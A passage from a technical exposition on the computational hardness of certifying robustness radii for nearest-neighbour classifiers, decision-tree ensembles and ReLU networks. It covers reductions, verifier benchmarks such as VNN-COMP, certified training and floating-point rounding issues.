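- its coordinate for element i is (f_i − 1)·s.

If no coordinate of y for a set containing i exceeds 1 − s, these coordinates together contribute f_i·s less to the ℓ₁ distance from y to h_i than to the distance from y to g. The coordinate for element i can offset at most (f_i − 1)·s of this difference, so h_i remains closer than g. For every element, a successful attack must therefore raise the coordinate of at least one set containing it above 1 − s. These sets form a cover, so if the smallest cover has k sets, the attack has size more than (1 − s)·k. Conversely, raising the k coordinates of a smallest cover to 1 makes g the nearest point. The radius is therefore between (1 − s)·k and k, so approximating it within a factor of (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for every α > 0, where n is the number of training points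 in the original class.

For the three sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} with s = 0.1, raising the first two coordinates to 1 puts the input 1 away from g and at least 1.1 away from the other points. Raising all three to 0.67 changes the input by about the same total amount but does not make g the nearest point, because g is then 0.99 away and the other points are 0.89 away.

For inputs of 0 and 1 and Hamming distance, which counts the differing coordinates, Barceló and colleagues also prove NP-completeness for every odd k. For k = 1, they reduce from vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest nodes that touch every edge of a graph. The smallest number of flips that changes the classification is one more than the size of the smallest vertex cover. Irit Dinur and Shmuel Safra proved in 2005 that approximating vertex cover within a factor of 1.36 is NP-hard, so approximating the smallest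 number of flips within that factor is also NP-hard. In practice, integer programming and logic solvers found exact answers in under two minutes for data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. In one example, flipping 13 pixels changed an image's classification from 4 to 9.

### A single decision tree

A decision tree compares one feature with a threshold at each internal node and sends the example left or right until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The examples that reach a given leaf form a box, because each comparison limits the range of one feature. The robustness radius is the distance from the example to the nearest box whose leaf gives a different answer. The distance to a box is the distance to its closest point, which is found by moving each feature that is outside the box's range to the nearest end of that range.

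For example, take x₀ = (0.2, 0.1) and suppose two leaves give a different answer from the one at x₀. The first covers x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ > 0.8, and the second covers x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.3. Reaching the first takes a change of (0, 0.7), and reaching the second takes (0.3, 0.2). The second is closer in all three norms, so the radius is 0.3 in ℓ∞, about 0.36 in ℓ₂ and 0.5 in ℓ₁.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute the ℓ∞ radius of a single decision tree in one pass, taking time proportional to its number of nodes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extend the method to every ℓ_p norm.

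### Ensembles of one-split trees

Most practical tree models add up the outputs of many trees. If every tree has a single split, the total is a sum of step functions, one per input. For ℓ∞ changes, the attacker can choose the worst value of each input independently, and *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses this to compute exact robust errors. For ℓ₀ changes, where only the number of altered inputs is limited, the attacker alters the inputs that can affect the total most.

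Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for every other norm. Moving an input past a step function's threshold gives the attacker a fixed gain, and under an ℓ_p limit the pth powers of the distances add up, so the attacker again faces a knapsack problem. The three flips A, B and C can be treated as one-split trees whose distances to the thresholds are the flips' costs. With the margin of 9.5, the radius is 0.9 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ₀, 1.8 in ℓ₁ and about 1.27 in ℓ₂.

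The rounding argument applies here too. Each input now has several possible changes, one per threshold, and the selection includes at most one of them. For every finite whole number p ≥ 1, the certified radius is within any chosen factor above 1 of the true radius.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a similar table with a fixed grid of distances. The grid can give the attacker at most one extra step for each altered input, so for 20 one-split trees and a step of 0.005, the certified ℓ₁ radius is at most about 0.1 too small. In a test on telling ones from fives, this method failed to certify 3.35% of images, against 3.30% for an exact solver, and ran about 70 times faster. Their exact ℓ₀ check also showed that, for every test example in a diabetes data set, a model trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes was either wrong or could be fooled by altering a single feature.

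### Trees with two or more levels

For deeper trees, Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input, at any distance, gives a positive output is NP-complete. They start from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and read x_i > 1/2 as "variable i is true". Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and −m if it is false. The trees' outputs sum to m for a satisfying assignment and to at most (m − 1) − m = −1 for any other.

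The paper does not use this to study approximation, but a small addition rules out approximation within any factor, as it did for ReLU networks. Every x_i starts at 1/2 − η for a tiny η, which makes all variables false. If this assignment satisfies the formula, we already have the answer. Otherwise, we add an input z that starts at 0 and a tree that outputs m² + 1 if z > 1/2 and 0 otherwise. This tree guarantees that an adversarial example exists, because the sum of the other trees is never below −m².

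- If some assignment satisfies the formula, raising the right inputs by just over η changes the answer, so the ℓ∞ radius is η.
- If the formula is unsatisfiable, the answer changes only when z exceeds 1/2, so the radius is 1/2.

The ratio is 1/(2η), and η can be exponentially small. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the ℓ∞ radius of tree ensembles within any fixed factor, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. In ℓ₁ the first radius is at most n·η for n variables, so the same result holds. All the inputs are between 0 and 1. A tree's output can jump at a threshold, so the trees need no large weights or extra layers to produce this ratio.

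The hardness result holds even for trees with two levels, because it is also NP-hard to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least K clauses when each clause has two literals. Let each clause tree output 1 if its clause is true and 0 otherwise, subtract K − 1/2 from the total, and let the tree for z output K instead of m² + 1. The two cases then have the same radii as before. So an algorithm cannot guarantee any approximation factor for trees with two levels, although it can approximate the radius as closely as desired when each tree has one split.

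Under ℓ₀ distance, changing the input z alone is enough to change the classification, so the radius is at most 1 whether or not the formula is satisfiable. The reduction can avoid this by using N such inputs and a single tree that outputs its large value only if all N exceed 1/2. The radius is then at most n for a satisfiable formula and at least N otherwise. Taking N to be a large power of n rules out approximation within a factor of d^(1−ε) for d inputs and any ε > 0. An algorithm that always returns 1 achieves a factor of d.

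### A set-cover forest

The ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ radii are hard to approximate even for ensembles in which raising an input never lowers the output. This follows by a reduction from set cover that uses one input per set and one tree per element. Tree i checks the inputs of the sets containing element i one after another and votes 1 if any exceeds 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If there are n elements, the ensemble also includes n − 1 trees that always vote 0. The majority vote is therefore 1 exactly when all n element trees vote 1, which happens when the sets whose inputs exceed 1/2 form a cover.

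At the all-zeros input, the ℓ₀ radius is the size k of the smallest cover and the ℓ₁ radius is k/2, so approximating either within a factor of (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard. The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so n is about half the number of trees and the theorem needs no conversion like the one for neurons. The ℓ∞ radius is always 1/2, so it again gives no information about k.

### Bounds from overlapping boxes

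Chen and colleagues describe an ensemble as a graph with one node per leaf of each tree. Two leaves from different trees are connected if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a group of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a common point, because this is true of intervals on a line and a box is a product of intervals, one for each input coordinate. The combinations of leaves that some input can reach are therefore exactly the cliques with one leaf per tree. For an ℓ∞ ball, the method first discards leaves whose boxes do not intersect the ball.

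For K trees with n leaves each and d inputs, the search takes time min(n^K, (2Kn)^d), up to a constant factor. This is polynomial if either the number of trees or the number of inputs is fixed.

For larger ensembles, Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups, find the largest total in each group and add these totals. The sum is an upper bound because the groups may reach their largest totals at different inputs. Suppose one tree outputs 2 if x₁ > 0.5 and −3 otherwise, and another outputs −3 if x₁ > 0.5 and 2 otherwise. The total is always −1, so the radius is infinite. If the trees are in separate groups, the bound is 2 + 2 = 4 as soon as x₁ can cross 0.5, so the certified radius from x₁ = 0.4 is only 0.1. Merging the two trees into one group makes the bound exact. Repeated merging eventually makes every bound exact, but it can take exponential time.

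The table shows average ℓ∞ radii for ordinary boosted trees, ensembles that add trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. The linear program is Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer program without the requirement that variables be whole numbers.

| Data set | Exact radius | Grouped trees | Linear program | Time, exact | Time, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.064 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
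| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 0.00035 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 47 s | 0.4 s |

On all nine data sets, the grouped bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. The clause trees show that no polynomial-time version of the method can guarantee any fixed positive percentage of the exact radius unless P = NP.

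Kantchelian and colleagues used the exact solver on a model with 1,000 trees, but when they retrained the model on adversarial examples, the solver was still running after a day. The retrained model withstood ℓ₀ changes better than any other they tested, but became easier to fool with ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ changes.

### Ensembles designed for fast verification

Another approach is to train only ensembles that are easy to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) does this with large-spread ensembles, in which the thresholds that different trees apply to the same input feature are more than twice the attacker's maximum perturbation apart. The attacker can therefore push each feature across the thresholds of at most one tree, so attacks on different trees use different features and don't interfere with each other. If the trees vote by majority, the attacker does best to fool the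 trees that need the smallest perturbations first, so sorting the trees by the perturbation each one needs decides robustness in polynomial time.

The training method prunes an ordinary ensemble until it meets the condition. According to the paper, this causes a limited loss of predictive power and usually makes the model more robust. The restriction is severe when there are few features. If features range from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.1, different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can split on that feature. With eight features, the ensemble can therefore have at most 40 trees.

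If the trees contribute numbers of different sizes, as in boosting, the attacker faces a knapsack problem again. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) proves that verifying large-spread boosted ensembles is NP-hard for ℓ_p changes with finite p, and gives algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the numbers involved. The rounding argument also approximates the radius within any factor above 1 here, as long as the radius is less than half the spread. For ℓ∞ changes, the attacker can choose the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately, so exact verification takes polynomial time.

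In the table, d is the number of inputs, α and ε are any positive constants, and "any factor above 1" means that a polynomial-time algorithm achieves that factor.

| Model | Norm of the change | Exact radius | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, real inputs | every ℓ_p | closed formula | not needed |
| Linear, 0/1 inputs, unequal costs | total cost | NP-hard | any factor above 1 |
| Nearest neighbours by ℓ₂ distance, fixed k | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ∞ | polynomial | not needed |
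| Nearest neighbours by ℓ₂ distance, k part of the input | ℓ₂ | NP-complete | hard only for factors very close to 1 |
| One nearest neighbour by ℓ₁ distance | ℓ₁ | NP-complete | (1 − α) ln n is NP-hard for n points in the original class |
| One nearest neighbour by Hamming distance | number of flips | NP-complete | 1.36 is NP-hard |
| Single tree | every ℓ_p | linear time | not needed |
| One-split trees | ℓ₀, ℓ∞ | polynomial | not needed |
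| One-split trees | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ | NP-complete | any factor above 1 |
| Trees with two or more levels | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ∞ | NP-complete | every factor is NP-hard |
| Trees of unlimited depth | ℓ₀ | NP-complete | d^(1−ε) is NP-hard |
| Large-spread trees, majority vote | ℓ₁, ℓ₂, ℓ∞ | polynomial up to half the spread | not needed |
| Large-spread trees, boosted | ℓ₁, ℓ₂ | NP-hard | any factor above 1, up to half the spread |

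## How to judge a claim that a certificate is close to optimal

Papers on fast verifiers for ReLU networks often describe their certified radii as tight or close to the true radius. The hardness theorems seem to refute such claims, because if approximating the radius is hard, no fast verifier can promise near-optimal certificates. The argument is valid, but it refutes less than it appears to. It amounts to saying that four statements cannot all be true:

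- P ≠ NP.
- The verifier runs in polynomial time.
- It accepts every ReLU network.
- It guarantees in advance that the true radius is at most a stated factor times the certified one.

No verifier in practical use combines a guaranteed approximation factor, polynomial running time and applicability to arbitrary networks. Fast incomplete verifiers offer no guaranteed factor, complete verifiers may take exponential time, and some developers verify only networks that they trained to be easy to verify.

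### Objections to the four statements

A fast verifier that is guaranteed to be near-optimal might exist, since nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but it would prove that P = NP. The networks F_D from the any-factor proof have an ℓ∞ radius below 1/2 if a 3-SAT formula is satisfiable and at least D otherwise, so the verifier could be used to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Anyone who claims such a guarantee can therefore be asked to demonstrate it on networks built from 3-SAT formulas. Verifiers built on the triangle relaxation can't have this guarantee even if P = NP, because that relaxation underestimates some radii by arbitrarily large factors.

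A related argument applies even if the time to search for a certificate is unlimited. Suppose every network had a near-optimal certificate that could be checked in polynomial time. For an unsatisfiable formula and a large enough D, a certified radius above 1/2 for F_D would then be a short proof that no satisfying assignment exists. NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect. So unless NP = coNP, some networks have only very long near-optimal certificates.

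Polynomial time is also a crude stand-in for "fast". An algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps on n units is exponential, yet it needs only about 22,000 steps for 10,000 units, while an n¹⁰ algorithm would need 10⁴⁰. The theorems don't determine the difficulty at any particular size, which is why complete verifiers are worth building. But a complete verifier with a time limit of 100 seconds may stop without an answer. Its running time is bounded, so the theorems apply to it as they do to any incomplete verifier.

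The most serious objection is that nobody trains a clause network. Soltanalian says that his theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, and a verifier could be near-optimal on every network that anyone deploys. But guaranteeing this would require a precisely defined class of networks, which "trained networks" is not, and a proof for that class. Such a proof is possible for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and nonnegative output weights. Adding random noise to the weights does not remove the hardness.

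How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it represents its function. A program called Relusplitter takes a network and a property and replaces units that never switch with units that do, producing an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes networks made this way among its test problems. The choice of representation matters in audits because the network's supplier may not want its flaws found.

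Finally, a user may not need a guarantee in advance. A hospital or a carmaker cares about how good the certificate is for its own network and inputs. The theorems don't rule out a good certificate in that case, or a proof that it is good.

### Enclosing the radius from both sides

At any input, the true radius R lies between the certified radius r and the size s of an adversarial example, so

R/r ≤ s/r.

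The ratio s/r is therefore a proven upper bound on the certificate's error at that input. We can compute it only after running both the verifier and the attack, and it doesn't bound the error at other inputs. If a polynomial-time verifier and a polynomial-time attack always produced a ratio below some fixed factor, together they would solve the gap problem. So unless P = NP, every such pair produces a large ratio on some networks.

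The 2018 experiments by Weng and colleagues show how informative the enclosure can be. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances over 100 images for networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR (small colour photographs). The certificates come from Fast-Lin.

| Network | Certificate | Exact radius | Attack | Attack ÷ certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
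| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | unknown | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.1303 | 16 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | unknown | 0.0235 | 14 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | unknown | 0.0218 | 16 |

On the smallest network, the enclosure alone gives an upper bound of 2.6 on the average loss factor, and the true factor is 2.5. The attack's bound was only 4% too large, so almost all of the gap came from the verifier.

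On the seven-layer network, the attack's bound is 16 times the certificate's, and exact solving was infeasible, so the certificate could be nearly optimal and the attack poor, or the reverse. If pixel values span a range of width 1, one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The certificate covers about a third of a step, so it rules out no change that can occur in such an image. The attack succeeded with changes of 5.6 steps. It remained unknown whether the network withstands changes of one to five steps.

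When depth increased from two to four layers on MNIST, the certificate fell to about a quarter of its size while the attack distance barely changed. This may mean the certificate became looser, since errors in bound propagation build up from layer to layer. But the numbers would be the same if the true radius had fallen fourfold and the attack had missed the closer adversarial examples.

These figures are averages, so the gaps for individual images can be much wider. Each figure also concerns a change to one randomly chosen wrong class, while the robustness radius is the distance to the nearest wrong class, which may be smaller.

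Replacing the certificate with an estimate makes the enclosure look tighter without proving that it is. For the seven-layer network, CLEVER estimated the radius at 0.0112, about half the attack distance, but its estimates can exceed the true radius.

### Buying tightness with time

A stronger attack can narrow the gap by lowering the upper bound, and branch and bound can narrow it by raising the lower bound. Branch and bound splits an inconclusive problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is linear in each case, so the relaxation is exact for that unit. The method then splits any case that is still inconclusive.

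The cut network of a triangle graph has a maximum output of 2 on the unit box. The triangle linear program returns an upper bound of 3, so it can't prove that the output never exceeds 2.1.

1. Split on whether x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₁ ≤ x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first edge contributes exactly x₁ − x₂, but the relaxation still allows 1 for each of the other edges. The bound stays at 3.
2. Within that case, split on x₂ and x₃. If x₂ ≥ x₃, the bound drops to 2 and this case is finished. If x₃ ≥ x₂, the bound is still 3, reached at x₁ = x₃ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where the relaxation counts 1 for an edge whose ends are equal.
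3. Split that remaining case on x₁ and x₃. Both halves have a bound of 2.

The case x₁ ≤ x₂ works the same way. The whole proof takes 11 linear programs and ends with six finished cases, one for each ordering of the inputs. The overall bound is the largest bound among all open and finished cases. It stays at 3 until the last open case closes, so extra time does not necessarily improve a bound steadily.

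The order in which a verifier checks cases matters when a network is unsafe, because a single counterexample ends the search, whereas a proof of safety has to close every case in any order. In their paper on branch-and-bound trees, Zhang and colleagues first visit the cases that look most likely to contain a counterexample. They report speedups of up to 25 times on networks that classify digits and up to 80 times on networks that classify photographs, mostly on unsafe instances.

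A complete verifier checks one radius at a time, but bisection needs only a few checks to locate R closely. If R is known to lie between 0.00134 and 0.0218, five checks at geometric midpoints reduce the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound from 16 to below 1.1. The later checks tend to be harder because the network's worst margin shrinks to zero as the radius approaches R, so the verifier needs ever tighter bounds to determine the margin's sign.

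### How far complete verifiers get

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2025 and 2026, verifiers gained 10 points for each correct answer, lost 150 for each wrong one, and scored zero on instances they left unanswered. The organisers ran every verifier on rented machines of equal cost.

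*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN came first. This tool runs bound propagation on a graphics processor, optimises the slopes of its lower lines, and uses the conditions from each split when computing the bounds. It won again in 2026, against twelve other tools on 24 regular benchmarks that differed widely in size.

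| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Instances | Time limit per instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 20 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | about 100 s |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
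| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 20 min on average |

According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of about 3,370 regular instances, or 94%. We can't infer that complete verifiers can handle 94% of the networks people use, because almost a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 units. Network size is also a poor guide to an instance's difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 instances allow changes to only one pixel.

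Of the winner's 3,164 answers, 1,182 were counterexamples and 1,982 were proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry that runs a standard attack and then bound propagation without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. Elaborate methods were therefore needed mainly for the proofs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperSimple, because the designers of the CIFAR-100 and vision transformer benchmarks had removed images that plain bound propagation could verify.

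Solving an instance also gives only one bound on the robustness radius. For example, a proof of safety at 1/255 shows that the radius is at least 1/255, but it could be fifty times larger. Measuring how close a certificate is to optimal still requires searching over radii or finding an attack.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Another way to get tight certificates is to change the network. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst error within a ball around each training image, whereas ordinary training lowers the error on the image itself. The upper bound is often computed with interval bounds. The optimiser can reduce it by making the network more robust or by making the bound tighter. To tighten the bound, it can set the weights so that few units switch within the ball, since a network whose units never switch there is linear and easy to bound exactly. Salman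 and colleagues' comparison showed this effect, as the triangle program came close to exact solving only on networks trained this way.

The tradeoff is lower accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss on adversarial examples with a loss on interval bounds. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, calls the networks state of the art. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe at the stated ℓ∞ radius. Adding the share of images on which the verifier timed out gives an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

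| Data and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
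| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At a radius of 8/255, the near-optimality result is strong, but it applies to a weak classifier. The verifier determines whether the network is robust on all but about 1.3% of the images, so its certified accuracy is provably within 1.4 points of the true robust accuracy. The tradeoff is that the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of unaltered images, while networks trained without regard to robustness routinely exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

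At 2/255, certified accuracy is 66% for the standard network and 60% for the wide one. The wide network may still be more robust, because its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the experiment does not show which width is better. The 2,994 timeouts alone account for about 35 days of computing.

A larger certificate after training can mean a more robust network, a tighter bound, or both. Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the average Fast-Lin certificate of a three-layer digit network from 0.022 to 0.173, and took this as confirmation that the training works as a defence. The certificates prove that the adversarially trained network withstands larger changes than Fast-Lin could prove for the normally trained one. They don't show that its true radius grew eightfold, because some of the increase may come from tighter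 bounds.

### When rounding voids a certificate

Most verifiers analyze networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x + 10⁸) and ReLU(10⁸), and outputs their difference minus 1/2. In exact arithmetic the output is x − 1/2 near the starting point x = 0, so the radius is 1/2. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the computer rounds x + 10⁸ back to 10⁸ whenever x is between 0 and 4. A verifier that does its own arithmetic in 32 bits without correcting for rounding would certify a radius of almost 4. That certificate holds for a 32-bit implementation of the network, but the radius is almost 8 times too large for a 64-bit one.

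Trained networks rarely contain such large numbers, but small errors also matter. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x/(|x| + 1), which always increases with x. In 32-bit arithmetic, its computed value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. They note that such discrepancies in neural networks are large enough to invalidate many safety proofs.

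A practical safeguard against rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and to add an allowance for rounding in the deployed network. Verifying the code that actually runs is less practical. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs, including activation functions, single layers and networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%.

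The competition now takes rounding into account when it checks counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the constraints by up to a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another correctly refuted it. Since 2026, the counterexample's input must satisfy the constraints exactly. If its output meets the condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

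Proofs of safety are harder to check, because a wrong one is discovered only if someone finds a counterexample or already knows the answer. For example, SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports the network safe if they stay clear of the forbidden region. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. SobolBox declared 204 instances safe in 2026, and the organisers counted only two incorrect results against it. A low error count is therefore weak evidence that a tool's answers are proofs. To address this, one benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks, and the organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

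Unsound verifiers also distort the enclosure, because the ratio of attack to certificate falls towards 1 as an invalid certificate grows, which makes the error look like an improvement. On the smallest MNIST network, a faulty verifier that reported an average radius of 0.080 would seem to be within 1% of the attack, although the exact average is 0.0777. The error is visible only when a certificate is larger than an attack at the same input.

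### Questions to ask about a near-optimality claim

Whether a certificate is close to optimal depends on what it is compared with. On the small MNIST network, Fast-Lin's average certificate is close to the linear program's but far from the exact radius. Competition scores are also relative, since the best tool on each benchmark receives 100 points whatever share of the instances it solved. Comparing a method with another verifier shows how good it is for the compute it uses. Judging how close a certificate is to the exact radius requires an exact solution or an attack.

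It also matters which networks and inputs the claim covers. In tests by Raghunathan and colleagues, a linear program certified most images on a network trained for that linear program, but none on a network trained against attacks. A reader should look for the training method, the depth, the norm, the radius and the number of input coordinates that can vary, and check whether anyone removed easy or hard images. Averages are particularly misleading if they include only the images on which an exact solver finished, because the images left out are likely to have the widest gaps.

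If the claim rests on a theorem, a reader should find out which of the four statements it gives up. The factor of 1.783 from Grothendieck's inequality covers only a restricted class of networks, so it is consistent with every hardness result, while the same factor for all ReLU networks would imply P = NP. If the claim rests on measurements, the useful figures are the ratio s/r for each input, the worst of these ratios, the number of timeouts, and the precision of the arithmetic. Another team can check a claim such as "within a factor of 1.2 of an adversarial example on 960 of 1,000 test images, with 40 timeouts after 100 seconds each", but it doesn't show how loose the certificates are on the other 40 images.
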